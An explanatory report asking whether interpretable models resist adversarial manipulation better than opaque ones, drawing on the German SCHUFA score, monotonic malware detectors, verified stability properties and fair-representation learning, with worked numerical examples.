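# Do interpretable models resist adversarial manipulation better than black-box models?

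## The question, the claim and the terms

A predictive model takes in measurements of a person or thing and returns a score or label. Each measurement, such as a person's income or the number of files a program opens, is called a feature. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, and antivirus companies use them to decide which programs to block. Because these decisions affect money and access, some people try to feed a model features that will produce the answer they want, whether or not it is right, which researchers call adversarial manipulation. Practitioners disagree about whether a model resists it better when people can understand how the model works.

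A German credit score illustrates the disagreement. The credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. In 2026 the bureau switched to a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA awards points on twelve criteria, and people can add up their own points at home. The current address, for example, earns nothing for the first seven months and six points after that. The points then rise yearly to 63 in the tenth year, and later to 75 at fifteen years and 94 at twenty. The age of the oldest bank contract earns up to 69 more points, with the maximum also reached at twenty years.

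An applicant who wants a better score can therefore look up how many points each year is worth. The old score used about 250 data attributes, according to the law firm PwC Legal, and the bureau kept its formula secret. Basic Thinking (2022) reported that the official reason was to prevent manipulation. Which score is harder to manipulate? A short public sum has few quirks for an attacker to exploit, but it also shows applicants how many points each change would earn them.

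### The terms

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree (a few branching questions that lead to a verdict) or a points score like SCHUFA's. An opaque model is too complex to follow by reading. A large neural network is opaque even to an engineer who has access to every number in it. Whether a model is interpretable depends partly on the reader. Between March and May 2026, German consumer advice centres recorded cases of people who could not work out why they had received their new SCHUFA scores, even though the score uses only twelve criteria. vzbv warns that these cases were unusually striking and do not show how common the problem is.

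A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards, without making the model itself less opaque. For example, the method may estimate how much each feature contributed to a score.

"Black box" causes more confusion than any other term here. People who build models usually mean an opaque model, which is the sense in this report's title. Security researchers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker sees only the model's answers, even if the model is a fully transparent six-line rule list behind a web form. "Query-only attack" is a clearer name for this. The opposite is a full-knowledge attack, often called "white-box", in which the attacker has the model itself. Journalists use "black box" more loosely. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* reports a headline from Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk, where the complaint was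 that the credit bureau would not disclose its method. A company can keep even a very simple formula secret, so a model that is a black box in this sense may not be opaque.

Evasion means changing an input at scoring time so that the model gives the result the attacker wants. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), a white paper on machine learning security, gives the example of small black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misidentify road signs. Impersonation, or mimicry, is evasion by copying the features of another person or thing that gets a good result. Neither requires the attacker to alter the model. Corrupting the training data and stealing the model are different attacks with different defences.

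A model can be called secure or insecure only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources that takes. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) organises the field by the adversary's goals and capabilities. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence in place, and a defence that has faced only non-adaptive attacks has been tested only weakly.

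### Hall's proposal

Patrick Hall, who worked at the machine learning company H2O.ai, argued for readable models in *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, including Hall, date it to 20 March 2019 in their notes. Hall had in mind the linear and tree-based models that ordinary companies run on tables of past cases. He described himself as "no security expert" and wrote the article to "brainstorm", hoping to get security experts talking to practitioners. The article describes six kinds of attack and suggests defences for each, but reports no experiments.

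Two sentences in it bear on interpretable models, and both claim less in context than they seem to on their own.

In the advice on adversarial examples, Hall suggests running a simple, transparent model next to the complex one. If the two disagree sharply about an applicant, the lender uses the simple model's answer or refers the case to a person. Hall writes here that interpretable models "could be seen as harder to hack" because their mechanisms are visible. The simple model therefore serves mainly to detect attacks on the complex one. This works only if an input that fools the complex model doesn't also fool the simple one, and nobody had measured how often the same input fools both in the setting Hall describes.

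*Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* (2019), a synopsis on H2O.ai's blog, offers a reason why simpler models might be harder to manipulate. Complex models gain accuracy by letting many features interact, so there may always be some strange combination of values that triggers an unexpected output. It is plausible that a model with fewer interactions would have fewer such combinations, but the synopsis only calls simpler models "hopefully less hackable".

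The other sentence is in the general advice near the end of the article. Hall recommends "interpretable, private, or fair models" as a group and describes them as easier to debug and "potentially robust to changes in an individual entity's characteristics". Hall's reason, given just before, applies only to the fair and private models. Developers can train those to put less weight on outward demographic traits, which an attacker could observe and copy. Being interpretable doesn't limit a model in this way, since a points score can put as much weight on a single trait as its designer likes.

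Hall's examples of interpretable models make the term even less clear. One is the monotonic gradient boosting machine. A gradient boosting machine adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds. The monotonic version is trained so that raising a given feature can never lower the score (or never raise it). Its owner therefore knows which way that feature can move the score, but the model may still have hundreds of trees, too many to read.

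The article distinguishes adversarial examples from impersonation. An adversarial example, in Hall's usage, may be a random-looking combination of values that happens to trick the model, while impersonation uses the information of another real or realistic person. In Hall's illustration, someone learns which characteristics a casino's model associates with big spenders, then falsifies their own details to get the same free room. Hall's listed defences against impersonation are tighter access, monitoring the model's internal activity, screening for suspiciously similar records and adding features that count them. The list omits the transparent benchmark model, which Hall recommends against adversarial examples. That defence would struggle with impersonation because both models would classify a well-copied big spender as a big spender, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the attack.

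Hall makes a better argument for readability elsewhere in the article, writing that a patient attacker can probe an opaque system with the same explanation tools its own team could have used, and come to know more about it than the team does. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues repeat this as their reason for recommending transparent models. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly argues that models whose behaviour is hard to interpret are hard to control. Owners who can read their model have a better chance of finding and repairing a weakness before an attacker finds it, provided they look. This does not mean that a readable model has fewer weaknesses to begin with.

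Later practitioner writing states the idea less cautiously. The security chapter of Hall, Curtis and Pandey's *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* starts from security writer Bruce Schneier's line that complexity is the worst enemy of security, and concludes that unduly complex systems are "innately insecure". Another handbook chapter, Packt's *Model and data security*, describes interpretable models as simpler to debug and secure, without the qualifier "potentially". Both arguments rest on general principle and may be right, but they add no evidence.

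### The case against

The opposing view is that anyone who can read a model's rules can see what to fake. SCHUFA relied on this argument for years when it withheld its formula, and Hall's own article contains a version of it. An attacker who can collect enough answers from a model can train a copy, which Hall calls a surrogate. Hall therefore advises companies to build a decision-tree surrogate of their own system and check what it reveals, including "how to reliably impersonate an individual who would receive a beneficial prediction". If a readable approximation is that useful to an impostor, a readable original should be at least as useful.

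Some evidence suggests that people respond to a published score. A few consumers in the vzbv cases felt forced to arrange their lives around it, for instance by hesitating to switch to a cheaper provider. This is not fraud, but it also makes the score a worse predictor of repayment, because someone who keeps an overpriced contract to protect a score has changed a feature without becoming any more likely to repay a loan.

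In response, defenders of openness can cite computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Peter Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recounts how the security community has spent decades rejecting the idea that hiding how a system works protects it. The analogy is imperfect because a published scoring rule has no equivalent of the secret key that still protects a published encryption method. Its main remaining protection is the difficulty of changing the inputs.

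That difficulty can be considerable. An applicant who knows that twenty years at one address bring 94 points, but who moved more recently, cannot simply enter a higher number, because SCHUFA calculates from the records it holds. One man in the vzbv cases who wanted the age of his address corrected learned that he would first have to pay for an official proof of registration and submit it.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

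If Germans with high SCHUFA scores default more often in a few years than they did before, that alone would not show that publishing the scoring formula was the cause. In the same reform, the credit bureau also changed the type of score and cut the inputs from about 250 to twelve. Isolating the effect of readability requires holding four other factors constant.

Accuracy comes first, because a useless model can be very hard to game. For example, a lender that refuses every applicant will never approve an impostor. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. For a malware scanner, it splits into the detection rate, which is the share of malicious programs flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless programs flagged. A scanner that flags nearly everything will also catch nearly every disguised program, so two scanners should be compared on resistance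 to evasion only at the same false positive rate. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* contains a theorem on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness for models that learn from limited data, which is a reason to check whether a model that looks robust became so by losing accuracy.

For a fair comparison, the two models must also use the same features. Suppose a lender's interpretable model uses only features that are hard to alter, such as the age of a bank contract, while its black-box model also uses what applicants type into a form. Any difference in how well the models resist manipulation would then come mostly from the form entries. The lender could limit the black-box model to the hard-to-alter features too.

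A fair comparison also requires attackers to have equal knowledge of each model. If one attacker has full knowledge of a published scorecard and another can only query a hidden neural network, the test compares the attackers rather than the models. The attackers must also make equal effort. An attack built for neural networks may fail on a rule list simply because it doesn't suit that type of model, so each model should face an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for it.

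Holding knowledge equal, however, leaves out the opponents' worry that readable models end up in public view. Testing that worry requires comparing a disclosed model with the same model kept secret. Readability and disclosure do not have to go together. Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, and such a duty can apply to a simple model or a complicated one. Disclosure can also be partial. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) summarises press investigations reporting that banks can buy a separate SCHUFA mortgage score with other criteria and weights, and that business customers can draw on a pool of up to 40 further data items. An applicant who has optimised the public score may therefore be assessed on a different one.

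The last condition is how much money, time and risk of punishment each change involves for the attacker. Almost any model will look weak in a study that lets the attacker alter any feature without spending or risking anything. If a study assumes that the same changes are harder to make against one model than another, that assumption determines the result in advance.

### Three properties to keep apart

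SCHUFA's rule for the age of an address is readable, monotonic and stable, three properties that people tend to treat as one. It is monotonic because more years at an address never lower the score. It is stable in the sense that changing this feature alone can move the score by at most 94 points, about a tenth of the width of the scale.

Readability, monotonicity and stability are separate properties, and a model can have some without the others. A rule that refuses every applicant with less than seven months at their address is readable and monotonic, yet one more day at the address can turn a refusal into an approval. A boosted model with hundreds of trees can be monotonic even if nobody can read it, and an opaque model can cap what any one feature contributes. Hall's phrase about robustness to changes in a person's characteristics is a claim about stability, which neither readability nor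 monotonicity guarantees.

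## What a monotonic constraint proves

An attacker who can only add things to an item provably cannot evade a monotonic model. Researchers have worked out most of the theory on malware, where adding things is easy. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides et al., 2018) gives the definition. If a program's features are a list of numbers x, then x ≤ x′ means that no number in x is larger than its counterpart in x′. A detector f is monotonic if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). When a higher score means "more likely to be malware", an attacker who can only increase features can never lower the score.

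The definition applies to changes of any size, so the attacker may add one feature or ten thousand. But it doesn't cover changes that raise one feature while lowering another, which may move the score in either direction.

### Why attackers add rather than remove

A malicious program needs certain parts to work. Ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its author can't easily remove those operations, but can easily add a few pointless ones. Digital signatures are the opposite, because anyone can strip Microsoft's signature from a program, but getting Microsoft to sign malware is very hard. The incentives are also one-sided, since malware authors want their programs to pass as harmless, while few people gain from having a harmless program blocked.

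Spammers have long done the same by padding messages with words typical of legitimate email. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine out of ten papers on evading detectors of malicious PDFs used an attacker who only adds content.

The proof needs features that reflect this asymmetry, and raw measurements often don't. Incer and colleagues started with 13 categories of features and asked whether an attacker could easily switch each one on, off, both or neither. They dropped the features that an attacker can move both ways, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept eight categories, several of them after a redesign. Their signature feature equals 1 when a trusted signature is missing, so that stripping a signature raises suspicion. Programs can load the same library in two ways, and an attacker who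 swaps one for the other would lower one feature while raising another, so the researchers merged the two features. These decisions rest on judgement. For example, Incer and colleagues describe removing an imported library as "not trivial", which doesn't rule it out.

### How training enforces the constraint

Each tree in a boosted model sends an input left or right at a series of splits until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees. If no tree's output can fall when a feature rises, the sum can't fall either, so it is enough to constrain each tree separately.

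The usual method of enforcing a monotonic constraint in a decision tree appears in *grower.py*, a source file in the Python library scikit-learn. The tree starts with no limits on its values. When a split uses a constrained feature, the program computes the midpoint of the two new branches' provisional values. For an increasing constraint, the midpoint becomes a ceiling for all later values on the left branch, where the feature is low, and a floor for all later values on the right. When a split uses an unconstrained feature, the new branches keep the parent's limits. XGBoost, the boosting library that Incer and colleagues used, has the same rule in *split_evaluator.h*.

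Two inputs that differ only in the constrained feature follow the same path through a tree until a split on that feature separates them. The input with the lower value goes left and ends at or below the midpoint, and the other goes right and ends at or above it. If several constrained features rise at once, the argument applies to each in turn.

The midpoint limit is stricter than necessary. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example in which the first split yields 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, which caps the left branch at 0.45. A later split on another feature isolates a group of points on the left whose true value is 0.7. The tree has to predict 0.45 for them, even though the matching group on the right has a value of 0.8 and predicting 0.7 would not have violated the constraint.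 Auguste and colleagues propose looser limits that track which leaves can conflict. LightGBM, another boosting library, now offers two less restrictive methods, but its default is still the most basic one.

Turning the constraint on does not always deliver the guarantee. *Monotonic Constraints*, XGBoost's guide, describes setting each feature separately to increasing, decreasing or unconstrained, so a model with one constrained feature out of fifty has a guarantee for only that feature. LightGBM cannot constrain categorical features, and the constraint does not apply to the small linear formulas it can optionally fit in each leaf.

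In the simpler case of a linear model, the detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the item if the sum reaches a threshold. The score is monotonic if no feature or weight is negative. Fleshman and colleagues ensure that no weight is negative by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of harmless programs end up with weights near zero, so they have almost no effect on individual verdicts, though they still influence where training puts the threshold.

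A neural network chains many such weighted sums, with a simple function applied between layers. If every weight is non-negative and that function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any later value. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, explains that an ordinary network can learn that A and B without C means malware, which an attacker can evade by adding C. The constrained network cannot learn such a rule. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, and the best network from that experiment did worse on every measure. One suspected reason was that a small negative weight can still have a large effect if a later layer multiplies it by a large positive one.

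The constraint must apply to every layer. Fleshman and colleagues did this in practice, but they describe the requirement as non-negative weights in the final layer and non-negative inputs to it. That is too weak, because an intermediate value can stay above zero and still fall when the attacker adds a feature. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built a network with only the final layer constrained, and an attacker with full knowledge evaded it every time.

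Herzog and colleagues also found a way to constrain less of the network. Most detectors sum their evidence, so a clean feature with a negative contribution can cancel a suspicious one. Their detector, MalSets, instead turns each feature separately into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the last step, which combines the maxima into a score, needs non-negative weights. The part that interprets individual features can be any network.

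### A worked example

Suppose a detector counts an item's suspicious traits, a, and its clean traits, b. It computes 3a − b and flags anything that scores 5 or more. A monotonic version ignores the clean traits and computes 3a, with the same threshold.

| Item | a | b | Ordinary score, 3a − b | Monotonic score, 3a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3 | 1 | 8, flagged | 9, flagged |
| The same item with four clean traits added | 3 | 5 | 4, escapes | 9, flagged |
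| Harmless | 2 | 4 | 2, cleared | 6, wrongly flagged |
| Malicious, with no clean traits | 2 | 0 | 6, flagged | 6, flagged |

Adding four clean traits is enough to get the first item past the ordinary detector. Its monotonic score stays at 9, and would even if the attacker added four hundred. But the monotonic detector also raises a false alarm on the harmless item, which scores 6 because its clean traits no longer count in its favour.

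Raising the monotonic threshold to 7 would clear the harmless item, but it would also let through the last item in the table, which the ordinary detector catches. No formula based only on a and b can avoid this tradeoff and still resist additions, because the attacker can add four clean traits to the last item and give it exactly the same counts as the harmless one. A detector that uses only a and b, flags the last item and cannot be fooled by additions must therefore flag the harmless item too. This holds whether the detector is readable or opaque, and whether or not it was trained to be monotonic.

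*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) raises a similar objection to monotonicity. The constraint also applies to harmless files, so adding content to them can make them look more malicious. The paper proposes a weaker requirement that protects only malicious files against insertions, but acknowledges that false positives may rise as the protection covers larger insertions, because heavily padded malware starts to resemble harmless files.

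Better features reduce the number of such collisions. Herzog and colleagues estimated the share of Android malware that a monotonic detector must score no higher than at least one harmless app. It was 32% when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when it could use every text string extracted from an app.

The example also shows that a monotonic model can still be evaded. The ordinary score, 3a − b, is already monotonic because it rises with suspicious traits and falls with clean ones. It would satisfy a library's constraints set to "increasing" for a and "decreasing" for b. The score fails because clean traits are easy to add and lower it. A monotonic constraint protects a model only if no change that is easy for the attacker lowers the score.

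In lending, the natural monotonic constraints often don't prevent manipulation. A bank may sensibly require that a higher stated income never hurts an applicant, but an applicant who can overstate their income still gains by doing so. An applicant who knows the model is monotonic also knows which way to lie. The monotonic gradient boosting machines in Hall's list of interpretable models therefore have no special resistance to manipulation unless someone chose the constraints with an attacker in mind.

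### The guarantee and its converse

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) states the guarantee for any set of changes an attacker might be able to make, not only additions. A detector is robust if the attacker can never use those changes to turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. To state this formally, let P ≼ P′ mean that the attacker can turn program P into program P′ using those changes. Let φ be the procedure that extracts features from a program, f the classifier that scores them, and τ the threshold for flagging. The detector is robust if, whenever P ≼ P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

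A detector is robust if its features and classifier are both monotonic (Proposition 1). Monotonic features satisfy φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) whenever P ≼ P′, so none of the attacker's changes can lower any feature. The proof is one line: f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ. Many other certified defences assume that the attacker makes only small changes, but this result holds for changes of any number or size. It does not guarantee that the detector is accurate.

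Proposition 2 states the converse, which is a more ambitious claim. If a detector is robust, there are functions g and h such that the original scoring procedure, f applied to φ, gives the same result as transforming the features with g and then applying f∘h, which is monotonic. (The notation f∘h means "apply h, then f".) Gimenez and colleagues conclude that if an accurate robust detector exists, then with the right transformation of the features someone could train a monotonic one that performs just as well. On this view, any loss of accuracy comes from using the wrong features, not from monotonicity itself.

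The proof is less helpful than that conclusion suggests. It ranks lists of features by the score that f gives them. The function g then assigns numbers in the same order, and h picks, for each number, one list of features that received it. The simplest choice of g is f itself. The "transformed feature" is then the detector's own score, and the "monotonic classifier" returns that score unchanged. So suitable features exist, but computing them this way requires already having the robust detector. The factorisation also doesn't depend on robustness. Even the easily fooled score 3a − b has one, because any score is an increasing function of itself.

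The proof also claims that the attacker's changes never lower a program's place in the ranking, which is where robustness is supposed to enter. This claim doesn't follow from the paper's definition of robustness, which only requires that a flagged program stay flagged, even if its score falls. Suppose a detector gives a program three points for each suspicious trait, subtracts one point if it has any clean traits, and flags scores of 5 or more. An attacker can lower the score of a program with two suspicious traits from 6 to 5 by adding a clean trait, but the detector still flags it, and adding more clean traits has no further effect. No flagged program can escape this way, so the detector meets the definition for added clean traits even though the attacker can use them to lower a program's score.

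The converse holds if programs are ranked by verdict, with 1 for flagged and 0 for cleared. A robust detector's verdict can never drop from 1 to 0 under the allowed changes, so it is monotonic in the required sense. But this version of the converse comes close to restating what "robust" means. Herzog and colleagues cite the paper as proof that monotonicity is "both sufficient and necessary" for robustness to additive attacks. That is correct for verdicts, but a score can fall without changing the verdict, and Herzog and colleagues themselves describe a score that never falls as a stronger property than robustness requires.

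Finding good features is therefore a practical problem, which Gimenez and colleagues try to solve with ERDALT, a framework that learns g from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one. The count of the first call falls and the count of the second rises, so neither count is safe alone, but their sum stays the same. Incer and colleagues merged their two kinds of library import by hand for the same reason, whereas ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. It assumes that each type of change shifts the features by a fixed amount, whatever the program, and trains a linear layer whose outputs never fall under any of the shifts it has examples of. Because the layer is linear, a long series of these changes cannot lower its outputs either. A monotonic classifier then takes those outputs as its input.

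If the training examples covered every possible shift and the layer satisfied the condition exactly, ERDALT would be provably robust. Its designers call it only "empirically robust" because a new kind of attack may produce a shift missing from those examples.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only the changes in the threat model. Malware authors can also rewrite a program, or compress and disguise its contents with a tool called a packer, which hides features instead of adding them. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their analysis, and Herzog and colleagues leave out removal and obfuscation, though they acknowledge that both are feasible. The defence still has some value against such attackers because it takes away their easiest option. Incer and colleagues aim only for this, and they also assume that no attacker has corrupted the training data.

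A less obvious gap is that an attacker can lower some features just by adding to a file. Many malware detectors use histograms, which record what share of a file's readable text each character makes up. Adding text raises some shares and lowers others, so a monotonic classifier that uses these features guarantees nothing about the file. In one of the tests by Gimenez and colleagues, such a classifier was easier to evade than the unconstrained version.

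The guarantee also does not make a model readable. The detector that Incer and colleagues built adds up 1,000 trees that draw on roughly 100,000 features. It does not need to be secret, because the proof holds against an attacker who has the entire model. In the worked example, 3a − b is as easy to read as 3a, but only 3a withstands added clean traits.

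## Why stability when one characteristic changes is a separate property

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define stability, the limit on how far one feature can move a score, as follows. Let F(x) be the score for input x. The model is stable in feature j, with constant c, if any two inputs x and x′ that agree on every feature except j satisfy

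|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

The definition lets the feature change by any amount, so it suits entries that an attacker can overwrite. It also covers every possible input, which makes it a global property. A local property holds only near particular inputs, usually those in a test set, and attackers can choose inputs unlike any of those.

If changing one feature can move the score by at most c, changing ten can move it by as much as 10c. Stability under single changes therefore offers little protection against an impostor who copies another person's whole profile.

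### A readable, monotonic score that one lie defeats

Suppose a bank gives 40 points for a salaried job and 2 points for each year at the current address, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. Applicants can work out this score in their heads. It is also monotonic, because neither a job nor a longer stay lowers it. An applicant with no job and 8 years at the address scores 16. If the applicant falsely claims a salaried job, the score rises to 56 and the bank approves the loan.

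If the bank now caps the job feature at 10 points, the same lie produces a score of 26 and a refusal. Only the size of one number has changed, so the score is exactly as readable and monotonic as before.

The cap doesn't stop every false claim from working, and it excludes some honest applicants. At 40 points, a false job claim turns a refusal into an approval for anyone with 5 to 24 years at their address. At 10 points, it does so only for people with 20 to 24 years, but the bank now refuses honest salaried applicants with 5 to 19 years, whom it used to approve. The bank could lower the threshold to 26 to approve the honest applicant with 8 years again, but it would also approve a liar with 8 years, since their entries are identical.

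Monotonicity fixes the direction in which a feature moves the score, but not how far. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the extreme example of the exponential function, which always rises and has no limit on its steepness. Monotonicity does rule out what they call a glitch, where the output flips and then flips back as one feature rises slightly. In their example, a college rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

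A model can also be stable without being readable. Suppose the bank replaces its points with two large neural networks. One reads only bank records that applicants cannot edit. The other reads everything, including the application form, and the bank limits its output to between −5 and 5 before adding the two results. An applicant who rewrites the entire form can move the total by at most 10 points, even though nobody can follow what either network does. This model also need not be monotonic.

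Readability makes stability easier to check. The owner of a points score can find c by looking up the most and fewest points a feature can earn, while the owner of an ordinary opaque model needs a mathematical proof.

### Five properties for security models

Chen and colleagues set out to train models that provably have such properties. They first sorted features by how hard they are to fake. An attacker can change a low-cost feature, such as the number of links in an account's tweets, with trivial time, effort and money. To check their judgement on Twitter accounts, they analysed 6,125 advertisements on an underground forum. Accounts with user names of four characters or fewer sold for $1,598 on average, against $298 for those with longer names, so they treated name length as low-cost only for names of at least five characters.

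They then defined five properties. The table gives each one with the setting they chose for detecting spam accounts.

| Property | What it guarantees | Setting for spam accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it | Score never falls with four features, such as accounts followed; never rises with account age or followers |
| Stability | Changing one chosen feature moves the score by at most c | Eight low-cost features, c = 8 |
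| High confidence | Changing low-cost features cannot clear an item that the model flags with high confidence | 98% confidence, one feature changed at a time |
| Redundancy | Clearing such an item requires changes in several groups of low-cost features at once | At least two groups out of four |
| Small neighbourhood | Small changes to all features together move the score only a little | Each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, score by at most 5 |

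The high-confidence property is a compromise between using a low-cost feature freely and discarding it. The feature may still decide borderline cases, but faking it cannot get an account that already looks very suspicious classified as benign.

### Finding violations and repairing them

The models in this work are sets of if-then rules, each with a number. The model adds up the numbers for all the rules that apply to an input and flags the input if the total is zero or more. In one of two alternating training steps, a standard boosting program adds a small decision tree, which the system converts into rules. This step improves accuracy but may break the required properties.

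In the second step, which repairs the rules, a verifier writes them as equations and inequalities over yes-or-no variables, then searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property. If no such pair exists, the property holds for every input. Otherwise, the pair it finds is a counterexample. In one example, the rules use an account's number of followers and the share of its tweets that contain links, and changing the share of links should move the score by at most 1. The verifier finds that for an account with 2,000 followers, cutting that share from 0.9 to 0.223 moves the score by 1.31.

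The system turns this into a constraint that the numbers attached to the two rules involved may differ by at most 1. It then retrains the model under that constraint and every earlier one, and the verifier searches again. Retraining also adjusts the conditions in the rules, using a temporarily smoothed version of the model. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more violations. Training fails if no set of numbers can satisfy all the constraints, which did not happen in the reported experiments. Training was slow, with a median time ranging from 25 minutes on the smallest dataset to three days on the largest, compared with about a minute for an ordinary boosted model.

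### What the properties cost

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 40,000 Twitter accounts, 422,672 links posted on Twitter, and 4,000 websites, half of which secretly used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency (cryptojacking). Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate, in per cent.

| Model | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
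| XGBoost, monotonic | 99.8 / 0.3 | 86.7 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 1.7 |
| Linear, monotonic | 97.7 / 0.2 | 70.1 / 2.4 | 93.2 / 18.6 |
| Rules trained for stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| Rules trained for high confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
| Rules trained for all properties | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | none reported |

The spam-account model with all five properties caught 5.4 percentage points fewer spammers than unconstrained XGBoost, and its false positive rate was 0.1 points higher. The combined cryptojacking model had four properties because redundancy doesn't apply with only one low-cost feature. It still caught every malicious site, but wrongly flagged about ten times as many harmless sites as the unconstrained model.

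Of the models in these experiments, the linear model comes closest to being readable, with one weight for each of 7, 15 or 25 features. It was monotonic on all three datasets but stable on none of them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, so a feature with no upper limit, such as the number of tweets, can move the score without limit unless its weight is zero. On spam accounts the linear model had the small-neighbourhood property, because its weights were modest enough that small changes in the features produced only small changes in the score. The monotonic XGBoost models also failed the stability test on every dataset.

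Capping easy-to-fake features worked better than discarding them. On spam links, a tree model of the same size that used only hard-to-fake features detected 79.9% of spam, while the high-confidence rules detected 97.6%. Tightening the cap on spam accounts by cutting c from 8 to 2 lowered the detection rate from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate from 2.1% to 2.9%.

A stability constant means little unless it is compared with the score's distance from the threshold. The stable models for spam accounts and spam links both had c = 8, and neither had the high-confidence property. With the usual logistic conversion from scores to probabilities, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9. A drop of 8 would lower that score to about −4.1, or less than 2%, so faking one feature could still clear an account that the model had rated 98% likely to be spam.

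A small constant can also mislead, because dividing every score by 100 divides c by 100 without changing any verdict when the threshold is zero. For the cryptojacking models, the researchers required c = 0.1 for all seven features, so the scores of any two websites differ by at most 0.7. A stable model that flags some sites and clears others must therefore keep every score below 0.7, or about 67% confidence on the logistic scale. No site reaches 98% on that scale, so the stable models have the high-confidence property only because it never applies.

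These results are proofs about the models, given the researchers' list of what is cheap to fake. They don't measure how spammers would respond.

### Whether one feature can flip the verdict

An applicant cares more about the decision than the score. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) calls a model sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone can change the decision. By this definition, the bank's score is sensitive to the job claim even after the cap, because the claim can still change the decision for applicants with 20 to 24 years at their address.

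Checking for sensitivity is hard, even in a model that anyone can read. Ahmad and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for sums of decision trees up to three splits deep, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to trees with a single split, which add up to a points score.

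The proof uses a score in which each yes-or-no feature adds a whole number of points and the threshold is half a point above k. The last feature adds one point, so it changes the verdict only if the other points add up to exactly k. Determining whether this can ever happen means determining whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly k, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Anyone can see that the last feature is worth one point, but it is hard to tell whether any possible applicant is close enough to the threshold for that point to matter.

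In practice, software can check fairly large models. Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 checks on models with up to 800 trees, including some trained on German credit data, and their tool finished each check within an hour. They also found that many of the input pairs such tools find look nothing like real data, so they steered the search towards realistic inputs. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, estimate how many regions of the input space are sensitive. This distinguishes a model that is sensitive in one small region from a model whose output can be changed by a single feature almost anywhere. The count fell when they regularised a model by penalising complexity in training.

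### What fair and private models guarantee

Hall hoped that fair and private models would rely less on visible traits. His O'Reilly article names learning fair representations as a method for fairness and PATE as a method for privacy, but neither guarantees stability when one characteristic changes.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, wanted to hide whether a person belongs to a protected group, such as women or older people, while keeping everything else useful. Their method describes each person by how closely they resemble a set of learned prototypes, and a classifier sees only those resemblances. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

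L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y.

The first penalty, L_z, grows when the two groups match the prototypes at different average rates. The second, L_x, grows when the prototypes lose information about people's attributes, and the third, L_y, grows when predictions are wrong. L_x works against Hall's hope because the method tries to preserve information such as a false job claim, unless the claim happens to reveal the protected group.

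L_z concerns group averages, so it doesn't guarantee that a decision will stay the same even when only the protected trait changes. Suppose a lender approves men who own a car and women who don't, and half of each group owns one. Approval rates are identical, but changing the sex on any application reverses the decision. The method of Zemel and colleagues can also use group membership directly, since it learns separate feature weights for each group. In their income data, being never married had a larger weight for women than for men. They found that their models treated similar people more consistently on average than the alternatives did, but that average doesn't limit how much changing one entry can affect a decision.

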